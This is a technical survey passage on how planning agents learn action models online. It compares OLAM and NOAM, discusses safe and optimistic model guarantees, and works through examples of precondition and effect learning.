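Li and colleagues give bounds for learning a rule that requires several of n yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. A learner that predicts failure whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 wrong predictions. The first success it didn't predict shows what value each condition must have if the rule requires it, and each later unpredicted success rules out at least one condition. But a learner that must never predict wrongly can need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times before it has learned the rule.

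The learner that guesses "it will fail" does so well because it sees the outcome even when it predicts failure, so it finds out if the machine started after all. But an agent that predicts failure and so leaves the machine alone doesn't find out whether it was right. Li and colleagues mention a related setting called apple tasting, in which the learner gets feedback only when it gives one particular answer, just as a person learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

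Walsh and Littman (2008) showed in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* that an agent can't in general learn STRIPS actions efficiently from raw experience, but can if the number of preconditions is limited. STRIPS is the classical planning format in which each action has lists of preconditions and effects. Counting the possible precondition lists makes this result plausible. With 20 facts, each of which may have to be true, have to be false or not matter, there are about 3.5 billion possible lists. Only 9,921 of them have three or fewer entries.

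Walsh and Littman also showed that the agent doesn't need this limit if a teacher supplies solutions on demand. After one demonstration of an action that worked, the agent has n candidate literals to test instead of up to 2^n combinations to try blindly. With 20 facts, that is 20 tests instead of about a million. Each later demonstration that the safe model didn't already permit removes at least one literal, so n + 1 informative demonstrations are always enough for one action. Mehta and colleagues describe later work by Walsh in which the teacher shows a better plan only when the learner has produced a bad one.

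The agent can then test for itself any candidates the demonstrations haven't ruled out. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison combined the two approaches in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* because the existing teacher-based method didn't necessarily make the agent explore.

NOAM has no teacher and starts with no recordings. In the experiments, Mordoch and colleagues let each exploration phase run until the agent had completed 100 successful steps or made 50,000 failed attempts. Allowing that many failures makes sense in a simulator. For a physical robot, a few demonstrations at the start would probably prevent more failures than any improvement in how the robot chooses its trials.

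### What optimism guarantees

An agent with a goal can plan with a complete model and learn from whatever goes wrong, without testing every candidate. Mehta and colleagues analyse such an agent, whose planner always finds a plan if the model contains one. As with any complete model, if the planner finds no plan, the task is impossible. If a plan fails, some step had a different outcome from the one the plan assumed. At least one consistent model predicted the assumed outcome, and the observation eliminates that model. So every optimistic plan either reaches the goal or reduces the version space.

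This limits the number of failed plans to one fewer than the number of models at the start. Mehta and colleagues give a tighter limit, the height of the hypothesis space, which is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each is strictly narrower than the last. Each failed plan moves the agent at least one place down such a sequence. For rules that mention at most a fixed number of facts, the limit grows only as a power of the total number of facts.

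That can still be a large number. With 20 yes-or-no facts and rules that mention at most three of them, their formula gives up to about 850,000 possible rules for each action. One failed plan usually eliminates many rules at once, so the agent should fail far fewer times than this, but the guarantee alone is too weak to be reassuring when the robot is expensive. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that even a polynomial number of mistakes is not always reasonable, and give learning to fly real helicopters as an example. They intend the analysis for settings where mistakes do fairly little harm.

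The agent may also finish with a model that is far from complete. Someone who drives in a city needs only one route to each place they visit and can ignore most other streets. Mehta and colleagues call a model adequate if it contains only real steps and is sufficient for every achievable goal of the kind the agent has to handle. Learning an adequate model can take much less experimenting than learning a complete one.

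The idea of acting on optimistic assumptions is older. Researchers in reinforcement learning had used "optimism in the face of uncertainty" as a practical trick for years before *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) justified it formally. The *R-max* agent earns rewards in an environment where actions may have random results. At first it assumes that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where such rewards continue forever. It follows the best behaviour under this model and replaces the optimistic assumption about an action once it has enough observations. Its behaviour is then either close to the best possible in the real environment or likely to lead it soon to an action it hasn't tried enough. With high probability, it reaches nearly optimal average reward within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

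R-MAX's predecessor, E³, explicitly chooses at each stage whether to gather information or use what it knows, whereas R-MAX always acts to maximize reward under its optimistic model and explores as a side effect.

Learning takes many more attempts in a random world than in a deterministic one, where one attempt at an action in a given state shows what it does there. In a random world, R-MAX needs enough attempts to estimate probabilities. For ten states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula in its proof requires more than 64 billion observations of each action in each state. Practical versions use far fewer. The method in Szita and Lőrincz's *The many faces of optimism* updates the optimistic model after every observation. In a test with six slot machines and 5,000 steps, it earned about 10.0 million points on average, compared with 2.8 million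 for a tuned R-MAX.

R-MAX also depends on the agent being able to return to earlier states. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which one action is good and any other leads to a state with very low value. A learner with no prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action the first time. They consider their results mainly interesting for environments where the agent can reach every state from every other.

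Li and colleagues developed their theory partly to explain why R-MAX works. R-MAX separates what it has estimated accurately from what it hasn't, and they show that this separation is what matters. An agent that acts on a single best guess can get stuck. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three routes, and the cost of each link depends on three features with unknown weights. It takes the middle route first, which costs 13. It then fits weights that match everything it has seen and estimates from them that the top route costs 14. The top route really costs 12, but the agent keeps taking the middle one and never discovers its mistake. A learner that keeps track of what it doesn't know notices that its data don't determine the cost of one link on the top route. It provisionally assumes that link is free, tries the route and finds the lower cost.

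A learned action model that merely agrees with the evidence has the same weakness. It may lack a step that is actually possible, and an agent that plans only with this model may never try the step and learn that it is possible. A complete model avoids this, as long as the true model has the assumed form. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) identifies the same condition as a major limitation of Li and colleagues' framework and proposes a way to relax it.

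When the condition fails, the optimistic model can mislead the agent without any warning. Suppose again that a grasp needs light, either from the lamp or through the open door. The agent succeeds with the lamp on and the door closed, then fails with the lamp off and the door closed. Only the lamp changed, so the optimistic model requires the lamp to be on. If the lamp breaks, the planner will report that the grasp is impossible, although opening the door would be enough. No observation has contradicted the learner's assumptions, and neither model will lead the agent to try the grasp with the door open.

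## OLAM: travel on cautious preconditions, then try one uncertain action

To test candidate preconditions one at a time, the agent must reach states in which the precondition being tested is false. OLAM (Online Learning of Action Models) uses a planner to reach such states. *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent the names of its actions, the objects around it and the kinds of fact that can hold of them, but no preconditions or effects. The agent has no task to complete. It repeatedly looks for a state where trying an action could teach it something, plans a route there with its current model, tries the action and updates the model. It stops when it can't reach any such state.

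OLAM requires the agent to see the whole state and assumes that a failed action leaves that state unchanged. It also assumes that preconditions are never negative, so an action may require the light to be on but never off.

### The sets OLAM keeps for each action

OLAM keeps six sets for each lifted action. In the table, "every fact" means every fact that the action's parameters can express.

| Set | Before any trial | Later |
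|---|---|---|
| P, candidate preconditions | every fact | facts that were true before every success |
| A, known additions | empty | facts that changed from false to true in some success |
| D, known deletions | empty | facts that changed from true to false in some success |
| A?, possible additions | every fact | facts that were true before and after every success |
| D?, possible deletions | every fact | facts that were false before and after every success |
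| N, failure sets | empty | for each failure, the candidates that were false at the time |

Let s and s′ be the sets of facts that are true before and after a trial. If the action succeeds, OLAM updates P, A and D by Stern and Juba's rule. It also replaces A? with A? ∩ s ∩ s′ and D? with D? \ (s ∪ s′).

If it fails, OLAM adds the set P \ s to N and changes nothing else.

P is the strict list of preconditions from the earlier sections, without the negated facts. N serves the same purpose as Q, the collection of most permissive lists. Every set in N contains at least one real precondition, though it may be unclear which one. The number of lists in Q can multiply after ambiguous failures, whereas N grows by at most one set per failure.

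### When a trial is worth making

OLAM looks for a state s and a grounded action that pass at least one of three tests:

- Precondition test: some candidates in P are false in s, and the set of false candidates is not already in N.
- Addition test: every fact in P is true in s, and some fact in A? is false.
- Deletion test: every fact in P is true in s, and some fact in D? is also true.

An action that passes only the precondition test may fail. An action that passes the addition or deletion test is certain to work because all its candidate preconditions hold, so the agent is unsure only about its effects.

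With OLAM's definitions, however, no state can pass the addition test. A fact stays in A? only if it was true before every success, so it is also in P. When all of P holds, every possible addition is therefore already true. Adding such a fact would change nothing, as with the lamp in the first section, so the agent can't see whether the action adds it.

The deletion test does lead to useful trials. Suppose the arm has opened a drawer once, while the cup was lying on its side. "The cup is upright" was false before and after, so opening the drawer might delete it. In the safe models of the earlier sections, "the cup is not upright" would now be a precondition for opening the drawer. OLAM rules out negative preconditions, so the agent knows that the drawer will open when the cup is upright, but not whether the cup will stay upright. It can find out by opening the drawer with the cup upright,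 with no risk of a refusal.

The precondition test allows some actions that earlier failures have already ruled out. Suppose two separate failures have shown that a grasp needs an empty gripper and a clear object, so N contains one set for each. A grasp with a full gripper at a covered object must then fail. But the pair of false candidates is not a member of N, so it passes the test and the published algorithm would have the agent try the grasp. If an action has k real preconditions and the agent can make every combination of them false, OLAM needs 2^k − 1 failures, one for each combination, before it stops trying the action when it must fail. Only k failures would be enough for certainty. For ten preconditions, OLAM needs 1,023 failures instead of ten.

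Real domains usually allow far fewer combinations than this. OLAM could also easily avoid the waste by removing from each set in N the facts that are no longer in P, then skipping any trial in which all the facts in one of these reduced sets are false. The remaining trials would be exactly those whose outcome can't be determined from the evidence.

### Turning the tests into a goal for a planner

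To find a suitable state, OLAM writes the tests as one large goal and gives it to an ordinary planner. For a grounded action, let P⁺ and P⁻ be a way of splitting the candidate preconditions into those that should be true and those that should be false. Let E⁺ be a set of possible additions and E⁻ a set of possible deletions. The goal is:

G = OR, over all grounded actions and all allowed choices of P⁺, P⁻, E⁺ and E⁻, of (every fact in P⁺ ∪ E⁻ is true, and every fact in P⁻ ∪ E⁺ is false)

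A choice is allowed if the set P⁻ has not already failed and at least one of P⁻, E⁺ and E⁻ is non-empty. Each alternative in G thus describes a group of states in which a particular action could be worth trying.

Lamanna and colleagues used Fast Downward, a widely used planner that accepts goals of this form, with a greedy search that stops at the first goal state it finds. The planner therefore tends to choose the first trial it finds a way to reach, which may not be the one OLAM would learn the most from. If several actions qualify in that state, OLAM picks one at random.

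The formula can become huge. An action with ten candidate preconditions has 1,023 possible choices of P⁻ for each way of filling its blanks, and the largest test problems had about 3.16 million ways of filling the blanks of all the actions. AMLGym, a toolkit for comparing action model learners, includes a version of OLAM that limits the formula's size. According to its documentation page, AMLGym's *OLAM*, the goal has at most 10,000 alternatives by default, and the program discards some if there are more. Each alternative can involve at most eight uncertain preconditions or effects.

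### One loop at the workbench

Suppose the arm has grasped the cup once, put it down, and switched the lamp off and back on. The door was closed throughout and nothing was on top of the cup. The state is now the same as before the grasp, and P for grasping contains four facts: the gripper is empty, the cup is clear, the light is on and the door is closed. Only the first two are real preconditions.

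One alternative in G is a state in which the gripper is empty, the cup is clear, the door is closed and the light is off. The only false candidate precondition for grasping in that state is "the light is on", and no grasp has failed with only that candidate false. If the planner picks this alternative, it returns a one-step plan to switch off the lamp. This step is safe because all its own candidate preconditions hold. The agent switches off the lamp and tries to grasp the cup. The grasp works, so OLAM removes "the light is on" from P.

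The arm now holds the cup. For another grasp, the only false candidate is "the gripper is empty", and {gripper empty} is not in N either. The current state already satisfies G, so if the planner stops at the first goal state it reaches, the plan is empty and the agent immediately tries to grasp with a full gripper. The attempt fails, and OLAM adds {gripper empty} to N and leaves P unchanged. OLAM will not try to grasp again in a state where "the gripper is empty" is the only false candidate.

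The arm learns as much from these two trials as from two tests in the one-at-a-time method of the previous section. The planner chose the order of the trials, and in the first it also arranged the state.

### Why a plan can fail on the way

The agent travels using a working model whose preconditions are P, the strictest consistent list, and whose effects are only the additions and deletions the agent has already seen, A and D. The strict preconditions make the model cautious about whether an action can start. Because it ignores the possible deletions in D?, it is optimistic about what the action leaves intact.

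In the drawer example, suppose that opening the drawer always knocks over an upright cup. The agent has only opened the drawer with the cup on its side, so the working model does not include this effect. The planner may return a plan that opens the drawer and then fills the cup, which requires the cup to be upright. The drawer opens, the cup falls over, and the attempt to fill it fails.

After the first step, OLAM moves "the cup is upright" from the possible deletions to the known ones. After the second, it adds a set to N, drops the rest of the plan and looks for a new goal. OLAM abandons a plan only when an action fails, and it doesn't compare the observed state with the predicted one. If no later step had needed an upright cup, the agent would have carried on and, at the end of the plan, made its trial in whatever state it had reached.

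OLAM also returns a safer model with the same preconditions and additions. Its deletions are D ∪ D?, so it treats every possible deletion as real. In this worst-case model, opening the drawer always knocks the cup over, so no plan relies on the cup staying upright.

The worst-case model is safe in a slightly weaker sense than the one defined at the start. Every step it permits will work, and every fact it predicts to be true will be true. But a fact it predicts to be false may still be true, because the model assumes that possible deletions happen, and they may not. This does no harm as long as preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, as OLAM assumes. If the arm's goal were for the cup not to be upright, a plan based on the worst-case model could be to open the drawer, which might leave the cup standing.

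### What the theorems guarantee

Lamanna and colleagues prove four results.

1. Termination: OLAM always stops. Each pass through its loop removes something from P, A? or D?, or adds something to A, D or N, and all of these sets are finite. A plan that goes wrong also counts as progress, since the outcome reveals an effect that the working model lacked. The limit can be high, because N can grow with every new combination of false candidates. For stacking one block on another in Blocks, OLAM starts with 11 candidate facts: the nine counted earlier, and each of the two blocks being on top of itself. Eleven facts have 2,048 combinations, for this action alone.
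2. Correctness of the worst-case model: every plan made with it works, from any state and with any set of objects.
3. Correctness of the working model: every plan made with it works if the agent starts from the state in which OLAM stopped and the objects are the same.
4. Integrity of the working model: from that same state and with the same objects, the model permits everything that is really possible. Integrity is their word for what the earlier sections call completeness.

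The results for the working model start from the stopping state because OLAM stops only when no reachable state passes any of its tests. In those states, the agent has already tried every combination of false candidates, and no action whose candidates hold could delete a fact that OLAM is still unsure about. So the working model and the worst-case model agree on everything that can happen there. If an exhaustive planner finds no plan for a goal from the stopping state, the goal is impossible.

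OLAM's guarantees don't cover states that the agent can't reach. In a room whose lamp has no switch, "the light is on" always stays in P, so the model is too strict for a dark room. The model can also miss effects. If the cup has always lain on its side and the arm can't stand it up, OLAM stops without learning that the drawer knocks cups over, so the working model's plans may fail in a room with an upright cup. If a trial takes the agent somewhere it can't leave, the guarantees then cover only the states it can still reach from there.

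Limits on computing time also weaken these two results. Lamanna and colleagues gave the planner 60 seconds per call, and AMLGym allows 30 seconds by default and stops after 10,000 steps. If the planner runs out of time before it finds an informative state, or if the program has discarded the alternative that described that state, OLAM may stop too early. The working model then has no guarantee, but the worst-case model keeps its guarantee because its proof holds throughout the run.

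### How accurate the learned models were

Lamanna and colleagues tested OLAM in simulation on 23 domains, most of them from the International Planning Competition. For each domain they generated ten problems with between 3 and 241 objects, and ran OLAM on them from the smallest to the largest. Each run started from the model produced by the previous one.

The OLAM evaluation compared the learned rules with the true ones. Precision is the share of the learned preconditions and effects that are real, and recall is the share of the real ones that OLAM learned. The working model can't miss a precondition or invent an effect, so its only possible errors are surplus preconditions, which lower precision, and missing effects, which lower recall.

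The working model's recall was 1 in every domain except Rover. Its precision ranged from 0.80 in Gold-Miner to 1 in Blocks, Gripper, Miconic, Satellite and Zenotravel. In 14 of the 23 domains, OLAM learned its final model from only the first, smallest problem. It needed the most problems in Rover, where it used five.

The surplus preconditions are facts that never change and were true in every state the agent could reach, like the light in the room without a switch, so no trial could have removed them. Some might block a solvable problem in a different environment, so a precision of 0.80 could matter more in practice than in these tests.

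Some actions in the Rover domain both delete and add the same fact, which OLAM assumes never happens. The fact is true before and after the action, so the agent sees no change and learns neither effect. The working model included only 65% of Rover's additions and 54% of its deletions. These omissions are probably less serious than the percentages suggest, because if the fact is also a precondition of the action, leaving out both effects changes no plan.

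The worst-case model has many more false deletions. On average across the domains, only about 37% of the deletions it listed were real, and in Floortile and NoMystery only one in ten were. Many of the false ones are probably harmless because they concern facts that can't be true. In Blocks, for instance, the model lists "the block is on top of itself" as a possible deletion. Lamanna and colleagues also tried assuming that actions delete only facts they require. This removed every false deletion in all 23 domains. But the assumption is wrong in Gold-Miner, where it also removed some real deletions and made the model unsafe.

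To measure what planning adds, the OLAM paper compares the agent with a version that explores at random. It reports average precision of 0.45 and recall of 0.63 for random exploration, against 0.99 and 0.92 for OLAM. OLAM's two figures appear to be swapped, since the domain-by-domain results average 0.92 for precision and 0.99 for recall. The figures for random exploration may be swapped too. In either order, OLAM leads by at least 0.29 on both measures.

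### The comparison with FAMA

Lamanna and colleagues also compared OLAM with FAMA, the offline algorithm that Aineto and Scala later used as a baseline. FAMA learned from ten recorded plans per domain, each about ten steps long. Five of the 13 domains show the range of results:

| Domain | OLAM: precision, recall | FAMA: precision, recall | OLAM: seconds | FAMA: seconds | Actions OLAM took compared with FAMA |
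|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5 | 510 | 80 fewer |
| Hanoi | 0.88, 1 | 0.88, 0.86 | 2 | 818 | 96 fewer |
| Grid | 0.82, 1 | 0.81, 0.74 | 37 | 306 | 1 fewer |
| Parking | 0.89, 1 | 0.84, 0.84 | 184 | 895 | 47 fewer |
| Rover | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.51, 0.53 | 154 | 629 | 175 more |

OLAM matched or beat FAMA on precision and recall in all 13 domains. It also ran faster in every domain and took fewer actions in all but Rover. Lamanna and colleagues conclude that learning online is much more effective than learning offline, because the agent chooses the actions it learns most from.

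This conclusion is plausible, but OLAM and FAMA had different evidence as well as different methods for turning evidence into a model. Running FAMA on the trials that OLAM chose would have shown how much of the difference in results came from the choice of trials. FAMA was also designed for a harder setting, in which some states or actions are missing from the recordings.

### What the experiments leave out

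Lamanna and colleagues don't report how many of OLAM's trials failed or assign a penalty to failure, and the action counts probably include only the attempts that worked. In Hanoi, the puzzle in which discs of different sizes move between pegs, the reported difference of 96 actions leaves OLAM with about four if FAMA's ten recordings contained about 100. But a move in Hanoi has four preconditions: the disc is where the move starts, nothing is on top of it, nothing is on top of the destination, and the disc fits there. OLAM can't stop until an attempt has failed for each of these separately and at least one has succeeded, so it must have made at least five attempts.

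For a physical arm, the number of failures may be the most important result, and the design of the precondition test suggests it could be high. OLAM cannot favor trials that are likely to succeed, and it keeps experimenting until nothing within reach is uncertain, even when the answers aren't needed. NOAM instead starts each episode with a problem to solve and explores only when its plans fall short.

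The experiments also don't measure coverage, which a single surplus precondition on a common action could lower a lot.

The later study *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) gave OLAM and its own algorithm, OHCAM, 100 actions per domain, with failed attempts included in OHCAM's budget. OLAM solved 20% of the test problems in Satellite and none in the other five domains. The standard deviation in Satellite was 40 percentage points over five training runs, which would result if one run solved every problem and the other four solved none.

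The study was a hard test for OLAM because the other five domains have conditional effects (effects that happen only in some circumstances), which OLAM can't represent. The Satellite result is more informative. Lamanna and colleagues had found that OLAM learned this domain exactly from a single problem, but they set no limit on the number of attempts. The two studies may also have used different versions of the domain.

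### Later work by the same group

The group has since rewritten OLAM's code and released it as a Python package. Its PyPI page, *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning*, gives new results for the same 23 domains. The results are almost the same as in 2021, with an average precision of 0.92 and an average recall of 0.99. Rover is still the only domain with recall below 1, at 0.88. Average computing time per problem ranges from less than half a second in N-Puzzle and Hanoi to more than six minutes in Barman. The page doesn't give the number of failed attempts either.

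In 2021, Lamanna and colleagues named partly hidden states as the next step. The group's later learners handle weaker observations. AMLGym's *Passive Algorithms* lists two of them: NOLAM (2024), which learns from recordings with errors in the observed states, and OffLAM (2025). According to PyPI's *Lifted Action Models Learning from Partial Traces*, OffLAM can learn from recordings that are missing some states, some actions or some of both. Both learn offline and don't choose their own trials, so neither extends OLAM's exploration to agents with unreliable or incomplete sensors.

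The AMLGym toolkit has the same gap. Its *Active Algorithms* page, on learners that choose their own actions, covers only fully observable, deterministic environments.

PyPI's *CNF/SAT-based information-theoretic online action model learning*, a newer program from outside the group, describes a learner that chooses trials differently from OLAM, by taking the action it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. An attempt that is certain to fail would score zero, so this learner gains nothing by trying to grasp a covered object with a full gripper. It can also learn negative preconditions, which OLAM rules out. But by default it considers only the next action. To reach an informative state several steps away, as OLAM does with its planner, it needs one of its slower look-ahead modes.

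## NOAM: plan with the safe model first and the optimistic model second

NOAM (Numeric Online Action Model Learner) receives planning problems one at a time and, unlike OLAM, explores only when it fails to solve one. It also learns numeric rules. For example, driving a truck may require enough fuel and use some of it up. The numeric conditions must be linear inequalities that all have to hold, and the numeric effects must be linear formulas. Like OLAM, NOAM sees the whole state but is given no preconditions or effects at the start.

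### One episode

Mordoch and colleagues call the work on one problem an episode, which has up to four steps:

1. NOAM runs a planner on the safe model. If the planner finds a plan, the agent executes it and the episode ends.
2. Otherwise, NOAM runs the planner on the optimistic model. If this gives a plan that reaches the goal when executed, the episode ends.
3. If there is no optimistic plan, or the plan fails, the agent explores for a fixed number of steps.
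4. NOAM records the trials, successful and failed, and updates both models.

NOAM executes at most one optimistic plan per episode. If that plan fails, NOAM starts exploring, whereas the agent that Mehta and colleagues analyse plans again after each failure. While exploring, NOAM updates both models after every attempt, so each choice uses the latest evidence. If it reaches the goal while exploring, the problem counts as solved.

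When the safe model yields no plan, the model may forbid every solution or the planner may have run out of time. Safe numeric models can be very large. In *Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations*, Watted, Mordoch and Stern (2026) trained a safe learner on 50 recorded plans in the Satellite domain, and its model contained about 3,300 numeric conditions, compared with about 150 for their less strict learner. So NOAM may turn to its optimistic model for a problem that the safe model could solve with more computing time.

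Trying the safe model first reduces the number of failed plans, and the reduction is larger when the safe model can solve more of the problems. Watted and colleagues tested the same order of planning with models learned offline. In the Sailing domain, their less strict model used alone produced a failing plan for every test problem. Trying the safe model first cut this to 4% of problems, because the safe model could solve nearly all of them. In Satellite, the safe model solved only 6% of the problems, and trying it first lowered the rate of failing plans only from 35% to 33%.

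A plan from the safe model can also fail because of rounding. In a Minecraft crafting domain, Watted and colleagues found that the safe model produced invalid plans for 13% of the test problems, because small numeric errors built up over a plan. The safety proofs assume exact arithmetic, and NOAM's four steps don't cover what to do when a safe plan fails.

### The safe learner

NOAM learns its safe model with N-SAM*, which uses only successful trials. N-SAM* learns yes-or-no preconditions and effects by Stern and Juba's rule, numeric preconditions from the convex hull of the successes, and numeric effects by linear regression. Its predecessor, N-SAM, left an action out of the model until it had seen n + 1 independent successes, where n is the number of quantities the action's rule could mention. Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the improvement with an action that moves workers between two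 farms. The agent has seen it succeed three times, with 2, 1 and 11 workers at the first farm and none at the second. Three quantities are relevant, so N-SAM would need a fourth success. N-SAM* keeps the action but requires the second farm to have exactly zero workers and the other two quantities to lie inside the triangle formed by the three successes.

### Working out why an attempt failed

The optimistic learner, SVRAM (Support Vector and Regression Action Model learner), also uses failures. It learns yes-or-no and numeric preconditions separately, so it first has to work out which kind caused each failure. The safe model often makes this clear, because its preconditions are at least as strict as the real ones. If a state meets all of the safe model's yes-or-no preconditions, it also meets the real yes-or-no preconditions, so the failure must have a numeric cause. Likewise, if the state's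 numbers lie inside the convex hull, the cause must be a yes-or-no precondition.

Suppose a truck can drive only if its doors are closed, it has at least 3 units of fuel and its load is at most 5 units. The learner doesn't know this. It has seen three successful drives, all with the doors closed and the radio on, with fuel and load of (6, 1), (8, 1) and (6, 3). The safe model therefore requires closed doors, the radio on, and a fuel and load inside the triangle between those points. The truck then fails to drive four times:

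| Doors | Radio | Fuel, load | Meets the safe yes-or-no conditions | Meets the safe numeric conditions | Recorded cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | on | 6, 1 | no | yes | yes-or-no |
| closed | on | 2, 2 | yes | no | numeric |
| closed | off | 1, 1 | no | no | unknown |
| open | on | 2, 1 | no | no | unknown |

SVRAM sets the last two failures aside and tries to classify them again at the end of each episode. Suppose a fourth drive succeeds with the radio off, 8 units of fuel and a load of 3. The safe model no longer requires the radio, so the third failure now meets all the model's yes-or-no conditions and must have had a numeric cause.

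The fourth failure will stay unclassified because the truck had both open doors and too little fuel. This breaks a real condition of each kind, and the safe model is always at least as strict as the real one, so the failure will never satisfy either half of the safe model. Failures with causes of both kinds therefore never contribute to the optimistic model. This follows from the classification rule, although Mordoch and colleagues' description allows for a failure that belongs in both groups.

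Misclassifying a failure would do more harm than waiting to classify it. If SVRAM had recorded the third failure as a yes-or-no failure, it would have concluded that driving needs the radio. If it recorded a failure caused by open doors as a numeric one, the model might rule out adequate amounts of fuel. A later success could even put the failed point inside the convex hull of the successes, where no plane can separate it from them. Mordoch and colleagues warn that misclassified failures could undermine the safety guarantee, but N-SAM* ignores failures, so the risk is to the optimistic model.

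The drawback of waiting is greatest before an action's first success. At that point the safe model requires every literal and its negation, and it has no convex hull. If the action could depend on any yes-or-no facts, SVRAM has to set aside every failure.

### Clauses for the yes-or-no conditions

For each failure with a yes-or-no cause, SVRAM lists the literals that were false at the time. It removes any literal that was also false before a success of the same action, since that literal can't be a precondition. At least one of the remaining literals must be a precondition. These literals form a clause, which holds if at least one of them is true. The optimistic model permits the action wherever every clause holds.

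In the truck's first failure, the literals "the doors are closed" and "the radio is off" were both false. The radio was on in the first successful drive, so "the radio is off" can't be a precondition. That leaves one literal in the clause, so the model now requires closed doors.

In the earlier grasping example, the agent failed with the object covered and the light off. That failure gives the clause "the object is clear or the light is on". If a grasp then succeeds in the dark, SVRAM removes the light from the clause, leaving "the object is clear". Any other clause that includes "the object is clear" is now redundant, and SVRAM deletes it.

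These clauses permit exactly the same states as the alternative precondition lists in Aineto and Scala's complete model, but they can take up far less space. If ten failures each leave a different pair of candidates, the complete model needs 2^10 = 1,024 alternative lists, while SVRAM needs only ten clauses. The clauses also avoid OLAM's wasted attempts at actions that earlier failures have already ruled out, because any such attempt breaks at least one clause and NOAM classes it as certain to fail.

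### Planes for the numeric conditions

SVRAM treats each trial with numeric conditions as a point whose coordinates are the quantities involved, such as fuel and load. It then looks for flat boundaries with all the successes on one side and the failures on the other. A boundary is a line with two quantities and a plane with three, but "plane" here means a flat boundary for any number of quantities.

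To fit each plane, SVRAM uses a support vector machine, a standard method that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of points. SVRAM uses the strict version, which tolerates no points on the wrong side. It proceeds as follows:

1. Of the failures that no plane excludes yet, take the one nearest to a success.
2. Fit a plane between this failure and all the successes.
3. Cross off all the failures that the plane excludes, and start again if any are left.

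At the end, SVRAM drops a plane if another plane excludes all the same failures. The remaining planes are the numeric preconditions, and all of them must hold. One plane can exclude many failures. In Mordoch and colleagues' illustration, the successes fill a square surrounded by failures, and four lines are enough to exclude them all.

The truck's four successes are the corners of a rectangle, with fuel between 6 and 8 and load between 1 and 3. Its numeric failures so far are (2, 2) and (1, 1). Suppose it also fails at (7, 9), with plenty of fuel but too much load.

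The failure nearest to a success is (2, 2). The boundary with the widest margin between a point and a group of points is the perpendicular bisector of the shortest line from the point to the group's convex hull. Here that line runs from (2, 2) to (6, 2), so the boundary is at 4 units of fuel, which also excludes (1, 1). The remaining failure, (7, 9), is closest to the rectangle at (7, 3), so the second boundary is at a load of 6. The optimistic model requires at least 4 units of fuel and a load of at most 6.

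If fuel and load can each range from 0 to 10, all the possible combinations form a square with an area of 100:

| Model | Fuel | Load | Area permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 6 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| optimistic | at least 4 | at most 6 | 36 |
| true | at least 3 | at most 5 | 35 |

The optimistic model is much closer to the true one than the safe model is, but it permits loads between 5 and 6, which will fail, and rules out fuel levels between 3 and 4, which would be enough. It covers 30 of the 35 units of valid area and includes 6 units that are invalid.

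More trials improve the boundary but can move it in either direction. If the truck drives successfully at (3.5, 2), the fuel limit drops from 4 to 2.75, which is slightly too low. If it then fails at (2.9, 2), the limit rises to 3.2, which is slightly too high. Unlike a complete model, the numeric part of the optimistic model therefore doesn't narrow steadily.

The planes also depend on the units of measurement. Recording fuel in thousandths of a unit would stretch the fuel axis a thousandfold. Unless the program rescales the quantities beforehand, this can change which failure comes first and how a sloping boundary tilts.

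Mordoch and colleagues give an example of an imprecise plane from Counters, a domain in which actions raise and lower the values of counters. Lowering a counter really requires its value to be at least as large as its rate, the amount to be subtracted. SVRAM learned this condition:

0.52 × value − 0.32 × rate + 0.01 × maximum ≥ −0.29

With a rate of 5 and a maximum of 20, the learned condition permits any value above about 2.1, although the action needs a value of 5. The condition also includes the maximum, which isn't part of the true rule, because the data didn't rule out a nonzero weight for it.

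Since each plane lies halfway between a failure and the successes, its accuracy depends on where the failures are. Watted and colleagues learned from successes alone and simulated the failures. One of their methods places invented failures slightly outside the convex hull. The model is too strict if they are too close and permits actions that fail if they are too far. Another method assumes that an action would have failed in every state where the recorded plan used a different action. In Sailing, all but one of the actions have no numeric preconditions, so any numeric failure invented for those actions was false. NOAM's failures are real, but the agent finds them by acting, and they may be far from the limit.

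### Regression for the numeric effects

Only successful trials show what an action does, so SVRAM fits numeric effects by regression on the successes, as N-SAM* does. For each quantity, it looks for a linear formula that gives its value after the action. For the truck, the formula for the remaining fuel would be:

fuel after = a + b × fuel before + c × load

The formula has three unknown weights, so determining them takes at least three independent successes. Suppose the truck starts three drives with 6, 8 and 6 units of fuel and loads of 1, 1 and 3, and ends them with 5, 7 and 5 units of fuel. The only solution is a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0, so each drive uses one unit of fuel, whatever the load.

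If an action has too few independent successes, several formulas for its effect fit equally well. The safe model permits the action only where all of these formulas give the same answer, so it doesn't matter which one it uses. The optimistic model can also permit the action where they disagree, so its prediction may be wrong. In the earlier Minecraft example, the learned formula sets the number of sticks to four, when crafting really adds four. The safe model permits crafting only when the agent has no sticks. The optimistic model drops this requirement, so it predicts four sticks instead of six for an agent that already has two.

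SVRAM also predicts the largest set of yes-or-no effects that agrees with the evidence, which is every literal that was true after all the successes so far. If the light was on after every successful grasp, the optimistic model predicts that grasping in the dark will turn it on.

### Which trials count as informative

When the agent explores, NOAM divides the actions available in the current state into informative and uninformative ones. An action is uninformative if at least one of these conditions holds:

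1. The safe model permits it, so it is certain to work.
2. The state breaks one of the optimistic model's clauses, so the action is certain to fail.
3. If the current state were added to the successes, their convex hull would contain a known numeric failure, so the action is certain to fail.

The third condition uses the same inference as the earlier lifting example. Suppose the truck now has 1 unit of fuel and a load of 2. The point (6, 2) lies in the region that the safe model permits, so if the truck could also drive from (1, 2), it could drive from any state on the straight line between the two. That line passes through (2, 2), where driving failed, so driving from (1, 2) must fail too.

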